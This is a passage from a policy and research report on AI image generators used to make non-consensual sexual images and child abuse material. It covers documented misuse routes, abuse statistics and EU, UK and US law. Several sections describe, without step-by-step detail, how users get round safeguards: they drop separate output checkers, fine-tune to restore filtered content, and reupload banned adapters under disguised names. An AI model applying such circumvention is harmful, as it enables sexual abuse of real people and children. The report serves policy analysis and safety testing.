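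Full access does not solve this problem and can make it worse. To measure directly how quickly fine-tuning restores a model's ability to make CSAM, an auditor would need illegal images for training as well as testing. Using a harmless substitute would avoid this.

Auditors might avoid generating pictures by examining the model's internals. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) considers how to tell whether someone has fine-tuned a model on illegal images when the auditor must not produce any and the prompts that would reveal them may be disguised. It proposes combining several checks, including analyzing embeddings and inspecting the model's parameters, but leaves experiments to future work. If the approach works, it would suit a site like Hugging Face, which already holds the weights of uploaded models and adapters.

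## Observed misuse and the effect of restricting distribution

Where documented cases of misuse identify a method at all, it is usually a simple one. People upload a photograph to a service that makes sexual pictures on request, or they download an adapter that somebody else has trained. The main cases fall into these groups:

| Route | Documented cases | Evidence about the method |
|---|---|---|
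| Hosted tools with weak safeguards or none | Grok in the winter of 2025–26; websites that sell fake nudes | Users upload a photograph and type or click |
| Image editing, including inpainting | The same websites; early misuse of Stable Diffusion | Partly the websites' own claims |
| Adapters and other fine-tuned models | Models of real people on public sites; models on a dark-web forum | Researchers and analysts found the files |
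| Inversion | None in the main accounts of misuse | – |
| Activation editing | None in the main accounts of misuse | – |

Inpainting can work by editing latents, so internal edits play some part in misuse. But on these websites the operator runs the edit, and there is no safeguard to bypass.

### What police and school cases reveal

Criminal cases often identify only the kind of tool used. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), describes several cases involving schools. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Eleven boys had helped to make or circulate the pictures. The app could have used inpainting, an adapter or a fully retrained model, and the boys would have used it in the same way.

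The method is less clear in other cases. A high-school student in Romania used "deepfake technology" on 11 classmates, but that term covers nearly every method. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of fake sexual pictures spread through Telegram networks that covered more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. More than 80 percent of those arrested were teenagers, but the IWF does not describe how they made the pictures. Kamachee and colleagues mention dozens of arrests in early 2025, linked to an online community with hundreds of members, but do not give a method either.

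An investigator who has an illegal picture and the person who made it may have little reason to work out what happened inside the generator. According to the IWF, a picture's metadata sometimes lists the model, software and adapters used to make it, but people can remove this evidence.

Kamachee and colleagues trace how the methods developed. Before 2022, making a convincing fake took skill with photo-editing software or with older generators that often left visible flaws. The first people to misuse Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, but two techniques made anyone with a few photographs online a possible target. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method published in September 2022, could teach a model one person's appearance from three to five pictures, and inpainting could turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one.

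Neither inversion nor activation editing appears in that history, or in the IWF's chapter on how offenders make abuse material. This is only weak evidence that such methods are rare, because a finished picture may not show whether they were used.

### Adapters that copy a person

Adapters leave better evidence because many people share them openly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. People had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders had tagged 80 percent of them as LoRA adapters. The tags do not show how people made the other 6,890, which may include fully fine-tuned models and learned embeddings.

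The widely quoted finding that 96 percent of such models target women comes from a different sample. The team manually reviewed 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person. Of these, 2,008 depicted women. Similarly, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the larger set depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

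Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some creators reported needing only about 20 photographs to make a model.

How much NCII people made with these models is unknown. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data from these sites cannot measure it. One download can lead to no pictures or to thousands. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", and 257 of the 2,083 hand-labeled ones had titles that pointed to sexual content, usually by naming someone who performs in adult films. Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people on its pages, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's sexual purpose. But some downloaders probably wanted fan art or satire.

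Uploads also increased in response to new base models. The number of new "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the first Flux models, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Real people were the subject of 29 percent of the Flux variants in the hand-labeled sample, compared with 7.3 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants. Those first Flux models predate the safeguards that the company later described for FLUX.2.

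Closed communities share adapters too. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 models for making abuse material, including some trained to copy the appearance of known victims. The IWF calls open models "the tool of choice" for these offenders because they run offline and without moderation. Adapter files are small and easy to save, and removing one from a website does not delete existing copies.

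### Websites that sell fake nudes

People can use nudification websites without downloading a model. Kamachee and colleagues cite Graphika, a company that studies online networks, which counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023.

In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (2025), Gibson, Butler and colleagues examined 20 of these websites as they stood in August 2024. Nineteen focused explicitly on undressing women. None checked whether the person in the photograph had consented, and only seven stated in their terms of service that the person should be an adult. Nine could also place the person in a sexual scene.

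The average price was $0.64, which Gibson and colleagues compare with an average of $87.50 for a commissioned video on a forum that has since closed. The comparison exaggerates the fall in price because the lower price is typically for a picture rather than a video. But buyers no longer have to find someone with the necessary skills.

Several of the websites advertised inpainting, but the researchers viewed them only as visitors, without buying a subscription, so these are marketing claims. A website might run an open-weight model, a modified copy of one, or a model its owners built. This uncertainty affects estimates of how much misuse depends on open weights. If many services run modified open-weight models, as Kamachee and colleagues believe, a developer's safeguards could affect customers who have never heard of the developer.

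### Grok and the limits of hosting

The misuse of Grok's image-editing feature showed that a hosted model can also produce NCII on a large scale. From late December 2025, people used it to sexualize other people's photographs on the social network X. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualized pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 pictures and scaled up the result to the 4.6 million that Grok had made, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

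The total depends more on the definition of "sexualized" than on the sampling. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The 3 million therefore includes many pictures without nudity, and it does not separate pictures of people who consented from those of people who did not. Sampling is a bigger problem for the figure of 23,000 for children. That figure is 0.5 percent of all the pictures, or about 100 in the sample, so chance alone could shift the estimate by around 20 percent in either direction.

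Kamachee and colleagues quote a peak of 7,751 sexualized images in one hour, which is lower than the average of about 11,400 an hour implied by 3 million in 11 days. The two counts must have used different definitions or different sets of pictures. Even the lowest of these figures describes misuse on a scale that no one has documented for DALL·E 2.

Few observers would have predicted Grok's image-editing problem from earlier usage data. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues compared how often people mentioned various video models in sexual and ordinary discussion groups on Reddit. Grok's share of mentions in the sexual groups was 0.58 times its share in the ordinary ones, while the ratio for the open-weight Wan 2.x models was 1.39. Grok's problem began weeks later. A hosted model's record of misuse depends on what its operator allows, which the operator can change quickly.

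The operator can also reverse such a change. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people in photographs.

Hosting deterred some offenders on dark-web forums. The IWF reports that offenders on some of these forums warn each other against hosted tools such as Grok's, and that some forums ban members who try them, because an operator could trace the activity to a person. That risk evidently did not stop people on X from making large numbers of sexualized pictures, often of adults and in public.

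### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year, 40 percent more than in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 4,512, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586, which would make the increase 38 percent.

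The IWF found 6,310 of these images in six months, almost three times the 2025 rate. Comparing that count with the total for all of 2025 therefore understates the increase.

A longer view makes the trend less steady. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the figures for 2025 leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images:

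| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 6,990, by subtraction | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The number of images seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again, while videos went from almost none to thousands. IWF analysts believe that some offenders switched from making images to making videos, though the IWF does not record such switches.

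The figures for video lie behind a much-repeated statistic. In January 2026, the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported a rise of 26,362 percent, from 13 videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025:

$$\frac{3{,}440-13}{13} \approx 263.62$$

The IWF later revised the 2025 figure to 3,443, which makes the rise 26,385 percent. The counts describe the change better than the percentage, which is this large mostly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. If they had found 26, the percentage would have been about half as large, even with the same number of videos in 2025.

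These figures also count only what analysts found. The IWF says its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and that the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed. This is plausible because analysts saw offenders start using those models immediately, but the statistics do not record which model made each video.

AI-generated pictures made up about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF identified in 2025. They can still do serious harm because many of them copy real victims.

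Children's own reports are even harder to sort by how the images were made. Report Remove, a British service that helps young people take down sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images the children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these reports cover images made with conventional photo editing as well as AI.

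### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Comparing how people use different versions of Stable Diffusion is a rough test of whether a developer's choice of training data affects misuse. Stability AI trained version 1 on loosely filtered images from the web. For version 2, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. It released SDXL in July 2023 with a technical report that gave no details about sexual content in the training data.

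Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual pictures made with each version, using three search terms, and counted the modified models that carried a sexual tag. The last row of the table follows from their ratios:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual pictures | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Modified models with a sexual tag | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
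| Sexual models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary modified models | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

Civitai does not display more than 100,000 results for a search, so the true gaps in the first row are probably larger.

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1. It also had about 80 times fewer ordinary variants, so most of that difference arose because people rarely adapted version 2 for any purpose. The sexual share of all variants fell from 33 percent for version 1 to 17 percent for version 2, a substantial drop but much smaller than the drop in the number of sexual variants.

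The filter may have made version 2 unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who said that people abandoned it because it could not make sexual content. Another complained that the model was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which would have put off many people with no interest in sexual pictures. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's architecture or users' preferences could also have contributed.

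SDXL's heavy sexual use is weaker evidence than it seems that training data drives usage. Kamachee and colleagues infer from that use, and from the earlier complaints, that Stability AI resumed training on sexual material. That may be right, but the usage figures can't then also count as independent evidence of the link. SDXL could also have attracted more users of every kind by making better pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests, where a more capable and realistic model can produce unsafe pictures at a higher rate even if the developer's safeguards are no weaker.

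*No Safe Dose* also provides controlled evidence on training data, from experiments that varied the share of unsafe material in the training set. Nudity and sexual content in the output depended strongly on that share, while hate and self-harm barely changed. Model size hardly mattered. With no unsafe material in training, two models that differed threefold in size produced 16.3 and 16.6 percent unsafe outputs. With 1.2 percent unsafe material, the figures were 19.7 and 20.6 percent. Filtering therefore probably reduced the unsafe content that version 2 could produce, though some unsafe output is likely to remain after any filter.

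This fits the filtering experiments by Creţu and colleagues, in which further training easily restored what a filter had removed. People could have retrained version 2 in the same way, but few did, most likely because version 1 was still available and needed less work. The comparison is therefore good evidence that filtering makes a particular model less attractive for sexual content, but it does not show that people made fewer sexual pictures overall.

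### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Websites that host models can restrict them after release. Until 2025, Civitai's rules applied mainly to what visitors saw on its pages. Hawkins and colleagues point out that somebody could upload a model of a real person and stay within the rules as long as the example pictures were not sexual. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice that Civitai also put on some requests for models of real people. The notice limited the use to non-sexual, non-commercial pictures and explained how the person depicted could ask for the request's removal.

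In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. Payment companies had pressured it, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site deleted at least 50,000 such models.

Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the deletions, and users organized to save copies. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, most of them reuploaded under generic names that hid whom they depicted.

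Around a tenth of the deleted models had thus reappeared on one large public site within about two months. This figure doesn't measure how much use survived, because people may have saved the most popular models first, and use is likely to be uneven. In the data from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models made up 0.3 percent of the total but 9.6 percent of the downloads. Many people also had private copies. Still, a model with a meaningless name is much harder for a casual visitor to find than one with a celebrity's name on a searchable site.

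Hugging Face was slow to act. After Transformer sent it a list of offending models for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders. One of the models had been online for almost five months. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names contained words often associated with NCII or CSAM. Most of those words also have innocent uses, so the count is a poor measure of how many abusive models remained.

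Civitai had more success with its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for this in their samples, and the site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM and was removing five to ten a month. Checking uploads seems to have kept this material off a large public site, though fear of prosecution probably also deterred many people from uploading it there. Some of the trade takes place elsewhere. The IWF found 202 models on a single dark-web forum.

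### Does restraint still matter?

The re-uploads support what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguards and bans do little except inconvenience honest users. Capable models are already on an unknown number of private computers, and nobody can recall them. Careful developers lose users to careless ones, and a website that deletes a file cannot stop somebody from posting it again.

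Kamachee and colleagues reply that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone. They compare NCII with digital piracy. Determined people could still find pirated films, but one study they cite found that removing links to the films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with few technical skills, who may give up when the easy method is no longer available.

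The comparison with piracy is imperfect. A person who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, and the study measured those sales. There is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate, so somebody who wants one might search longer or lose interest. A single adapter can also produce any number of pictures, so removing nine out of ten copies may not prevent nine-tenths of the harm.

The point about teenagers is stronger, but it applies mainly to apps and websites. The boys in the Spanish case used nudify apps, so deleting adapters from Civitai would not have hindered them directly, although it might have made such apps harder to build. The websites that Gibson and colleagues studied rely on ordinary companies for much of their business. Twelve of the 20 let customers sign in with a Google account, and customers could pay through well-known processors such as Visa and PayPal. If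 those companies withdrew, the websites would be much less convenient to use, though the underlying models would still exist. Payment companies had already influenced Civitai in this way.

Restricting the release of new models may still be worthwhile after earlier ones are public, most clearly because new models can add capabilities. Stable Diffusion had been public for more than two years by the end of 2024, yet the IWF found only 13 AI-generated abuse videos that year. It found thousands in 2025, when capable open video models came out. Wan 2.x, released in 2025, accounted for 16 percent of search hits for the ten open video models in ordinary Reddit groups but 40 percent in sexual ones, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Search hits measure discussion, much of which may concern lawful adult content. Even so, people seeking sexual content were evidently still interested in the later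 video models when they already had the earlier image models.

A safeguard's value therefore depends on which other models are available when a model comes out. Filtering the training data of an image model with ordinary abilities may change little, because users can choose an older one, as they did with Stable Diffusion. A developer's safeguards have more effect if its model can do something that no public model can, at least until a competitor releases an equivalent without them.

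Counts of deleted and re-uploaded models cannot show whether Civitai's ban reduced abuse. The later rise in the IWF's image count does not show that the ban failed, because those images depict children, whom Civitai's rules already covered, and the count depends partly on where analysts search. A better test would be to compare how many adults report fake sexual pictures of themselves before and after such a ban and, where possible, to record how the pictures were made.

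## What the law asks of developers, hosts and users

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight image model trained on filtered data, along with a separate program that checks finished pictures. A user downloads the model, leaves out the checker and makes a realistic sexual picture of an adult neighbor who has not consented. Laws in the EU, the UK and the US differ on who has done something wrong here, partly because they bind different people:

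| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | Does the method matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on offering certain AI systems | Developers and companies that offer AI systems | Yes, if the user had to modify the system |
| EU ban on using AI systems to make NCII or CSAM | Users, with a possible exception for private use | No, as long as an AI system made or altered the picture |
| EU duty to mark AI output | Developers and companies that offer AI systems | Yes, because light editing is exempt |
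| UK offence on image generators for CSAM | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | No, because the offence concerns the tool |
| US crime of publishing NCII | People who publish it or threaten to | No |
| US duty to remove NCII | Platforms that carry users' content | No |

### The EU ban

An EU ban on AI systems that make NCII or CSAM began to apply on December 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Point (ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers CSAM, including fully synthetic material.

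A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification. The ban applies to users only when they use a system to make the material, so it does not cover accidental results.

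Neither point (ba) nor point (bb) mentions prompts, latents or activations, so the ban covers pictures made by steering as well as by prompting. Most ordinary retouching is unaffected. Point (ba) allows someone to brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, provided the edit does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. Point (ba) also does not cover cartoonish pictures or pictures of people who do not exist. These exceptions do not apply to CSAM under point (bb).

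According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that large companies face the higher of the two limits, and small and medium-sized ones face the lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore owe up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe up to €140,000. Many nudification websites are probably small enough for the lower limit.

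The ban also applies to developers outside Europe. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU.

### Is leaving out a filter a significant modification?

The developer in the example did not intend the model to make sexual pictures of real people. Whether the developer has broken the ban depends on how easily users can make such pictures and on what safeguards it provided.

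The recitals in the preamble to an EU law help courts interpret its articles but do not create duties by themselves. Recital 12 of the regulation lists safeguards a developer could use, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output classifiers, usage restrictions and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. An authority judging their adequacy has to consider foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification.

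A separate checker does poorly under this test because the developer can foresee that users will leave it out, as people have done since 2022. The developer could reply that deleting the checker is a significant modification, but then a filter that works only on users who choose to keep it would satisfy the law. It is safer for a developer to assume that the checker adds little and that the safeguards in the weights have to be adequate on their own.

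The Act sets no failure rate above which an outcome becomes reproducible, so it is unclear how effective those safeguards must be. If a model's safeguards fail on 0.5 percent of attempts, a patient user will probably get past them within two hours. An authority could find that the outcome is reproducible, or that the safeguards reduce its likelihood sufficiently.

The method matters more when a user does something beyond leaving out a filter:

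| What the user does | Reason to call it significant | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model | It changes the weights | It can take only minutes |
| Loads somebody else's adapter | It can give the model an ability it lacked | The user only adds a file |
| Learns a new word embedding | It takes sample pictures and computing time | The model and its software stay the same |
| Steers activations | It usually takes new code | The weights stay the same |

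"Significant" could refer to the user's effort or to the change in what the system can do. A ready-made adapter takes very little effort to use but can greatly change what the system can do. If effort is the test, a method that takes an expert a week could stop being significant once somebody packages it as a download. A developer would then have to keep track of what other people publish for its model, and its safeguards could become inadequate even though the model had not changed.

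### Models and systems

The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act refers to AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that uploads only weights might therefore argue that it has released a model and that Article 5 does not apply to it.

That argument has limits. The safeguards listed in recital 12 include data cleaning and refusal training, which developers apply while making a model. The recital also mentions open-source release as a factor in deciding how a provider should correct misuse, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties, but not from Article 5. A package of weights, code to run them and a simple interface also looks much more like a system than the weights alone do.

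A company that builds a product on an open-weight model is clearly offering a system. If a nudification website runs such a model, its operator has chosen the purpose, and the ban applies to the operator regardless of what the model's developer did.

The duty to correct misuse also depends on how much control the developer has. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, and recital 12 calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer distributed the system. A developer could still replace the files on its official page, improve the next version or ask hosting sites to take down abusive variants.

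On the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply it, with comments open until January 8, 2027. Questions about bare weights and removable filters are obvious ones to raise. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law, but the courts make the final decision on what it means.

### A person at home

The AI Act's ban on use applies to a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 regulation did not change that definition. The wording is therefore narrower than Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, which says the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make this material.

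The user in the example could therefore claim to fall outside the ban, at least while the picture stays on their own computer. An authority might answer that sexual abuse of another person is not a purely personal activity. The claim becomes weaker if the user posts the picture. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the Commission's draft transparency guidelines from May 2026 do not apply the same exception to someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticize the mayor's decisions. That example concerns public debate, so it does not settle whether the exception covers a picture sent to a few classmates.

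Users who fall outside the AI Act are still subject to criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce such pictures of a person and then share them publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

The law may also reach this user in another way. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system of their own. The new paragraphs of Article 5 do not state this rule explicitly, but it has some support in the Act's general definitions, under which a provider can be someone who develops a system and puts it into service for their own use. That definition fits a person who trains a model for abuse and builds a program around it, but it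 is hard to apply to a person who left one file out of a download.

The rules for general-purpose models are unlikely to fill the gap. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model may become its provider, particularly if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Gandikota and colleagues' estimate for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would put that threshold at 50,000 graphics-card hours, while fine-tuning can take minutes. The threshold also suits internal edits poorly, because most of them involve no training.

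### Who should answer for a removed safeguard?

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organization, supported the ban but wanted to protect careful open-source developers. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that no developer can guarantee that its safeguards will hold, because users keep finding new ways around them. They say that making developers liable for every conceivable use would therefore punish some who had taken reasonable care. They argue that a third party that removes the safeguards while building its own application should be liable, and that Article 5 should apply to the new system.

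Köver also worries that strict liability could hold back independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. A university group that publishes weights has one chance to get its safeguards right, while a company that hosts its model can keep fixing its filters. Few university groups could afford a fine in the millions.

The Internet Watch Foundation has instead called for binding duties on developers to build safe models. Its evidence that offenders prefer models they can run offline is a strong argument for acting before release. Liability for whoever removed the safeguard does little if the authorities can't find that person, and even if they do, the victim has already been harmed. Before release, a known developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it.

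These positions overlap. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also want safeguards in the underlying models, regular testing and a way for users to report weaknesses. They would exempt systems that people can bypass only "with considerable effort", and the optional checker in the example would not qualify. The positions differ on a developer who did everything feasible but whose model somebody still misused.

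Experiments on filtering and erasure show that existing safeguards in open weights last minutes or hours against a user willing to train the model further, so a duty to guarantee safety would in practice ban the open release of any capable image model. A legislature might choose such a ban, but it should do so openly. Developers could more easily meet a duty to take specific steps, such as filtering the training data, testing the model after fine-tuning and publishing the results. None of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported testing after harmful fine-tuning, so even this duty would change current practice.

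The EU's text is closer to AlgorithmWatch's position, since it requires reasonable measures and takes open releases into account. But it also requires that safeguards *demonstrably* work. This gives the Foundation's side some support, because a developer that has never measured how well its safeguards hold up will have trouble showing that they work.

### Hosting sites and enforcement in the EU

The website in the example stored the model's files. Article 5 bans placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A site that hosts files uploaded by others does not obviously do any of these, although it might if it offered a system under its own name. On Hugging Face, for example, the ban applies more naturally to the creator of a Space than to the company.

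Hosting sites have duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used it to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they had done to prevent this. These companies control the services through which people with little technical skill are likely to find such apps.

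Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that the Digital Services Act leaves too much out. Its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. It sets no fixed deadline for removing NCII, and victims have to find and report the pictures themselves. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to enforce the new ban fully and extend it to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which link a page about a named person to a nudification tool. They also want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have legal duties. Pressure from payment companies preceded Civitai's ban on models of real people, so such duties could have an effect even where a website's operator is out of reach.

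They searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, or one in six of the female members, and four men who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The association was often indirect. Eight members, all women (about 3 percent of the female members), appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Another 22 had a page on a gateway site, and many of the remaining results were search listings for pages that no longer existed or might never have held a picture. The audit shows that people seek such pictures of women in politics, but the one-in-six figure does not measure how many of these women have been the subject of one.

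National authorities handle much of the ban's enforcement, alongside the Commission's AI Office. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

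Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification websites were still online on the day the ban began, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. He adds that nobody can verify these sites' safeguards. This matters because a nudification site might claim that it only edits pictures of people who have consented. Recital 12 calls for such a site to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, and an authority, unlike a visitor, can demand proof. One day is too short to judge a law, but even a better-staffed authority will struggle with an operator that has no office or bank account in Europe.

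### The UK's offence and authorised testing

In February 2025, the UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill's definition of an image generator covered programs and other information in electronic form. An adapter trained on pictures of abuse would be a clear case. A learned embedding or a saved steering direction could also qualify if somebody made it to produce CSAM, even though neither can produce a picture without a model.

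This approach depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so it avoids the question of how much modification is significant. It is therefore of little use against the developer in the example, whose model has a general purpose. It would not apply to the user either, because the neighbor is an adult. The relevant British law for the user is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent. If the picture had shown a child, making it would have been a crime under much older law, whatever tool the user chose.

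An offence this broad adds to the legal risk for testers. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations to carry out such tests. UK laws often take effect in stages, and this power protects testers only after ministers have used it, so a developer needs to confirm that its own authorization is in force before it starts testing.

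In the EU, the new ban does not prohibit such tests if national law allows them. Recital 13 gives red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, as an example of legitimate use. However, the exception in Article 5 applies only where national law recognizes a defence for people who have a right to handle the material. A test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another, so a developer with teams in several countries can't assume one legal opinion covers them all.

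Authorization to test could considerably improve the evidence on open-weight models if it also covered modified models. If testers were allowed only to send prompts, their tests would have the same main weakness as existing audits. Testers would also need to know whether they may fine-tune a model, search for embeddings or steer its activations, and what they must do with any illegal images that result.

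### Removal duties in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which became US federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so, subject to conditions that differ for adults and children. The law covers "digital forgeries", which it defines to include pictures made with AI or any other technological means. A prosecutor does not have to show whether the user typed a prompt, loaded an adapter or edited a latent.

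Under this US law, a digital forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person who views the picture as a whole. The EU's recital 12 considers only whether the person's face, voice or body seems credible, however unrealistic the setting. A lifelike nude of a real person standing on the moon would fall within the EU's definition, but a US defendant could argue that nobody would take it for a photograph.

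Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. According to Shultz and colleagues, new rules in the UK also set a 48-hour deadline.

In the example, this law does not bind the developer, and it binds the user only once they publish the picture or threaten to. A platform must remove the picture once the neighbor reports it. The removal duty does not obviously apply to the model or to an adapter that copies the neighbor's appearance, because neither is a picture. New pictures made with such an adapter would not be identical copies of the first, so the neighbor might have to report each one. In July, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face, among other questions, whether sites that host models and image tools should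 do more.

### Marking pictures from a private computer

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The highest fines are €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Providers do not have to mark output when a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the picture. This exemption would probably cover correcting the brightness of the sunny street but not adding rain.

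The European Commission's (2026) draft transparency guidelines of May 2026 cover personal use and open-source licences in separate sections. Conventus Law reports that, under the draft, open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50, which applies to systems, not bare models. Developers should check these points against the final guidelines, which the Commission has since published.

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home is usually not its provider, so Article 50 does not require them to mark the output. That duty falls on whoever released the system. If the marking program is a separate file, the user can leave it out as easily as the checker. The article requires marks to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. A developer could try to train the model so that every picture carries a mark. Such a mark would survive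 the removal of separate code but perhaps not further training. The law does not settle how far a developer must go in building marks into the model.

People who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose that AI made them, with exceptions for clearly artistic or satirical work. The exception for personal activity can also apply, though the example of the mayor suggests it is narrow. The Commission offers free, optional icons for labeling such pictures.

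Marks and labels are most useful against deception. Someone who sees the picture of the flooded street can check whether it came from a generator before believing there was a flood. Marks and labels do much less for the neighbor, who suffers even if everybody knows the picture is fake. A mark could help an investigator identify the model that made the picture, but only if the user left the mark in place.
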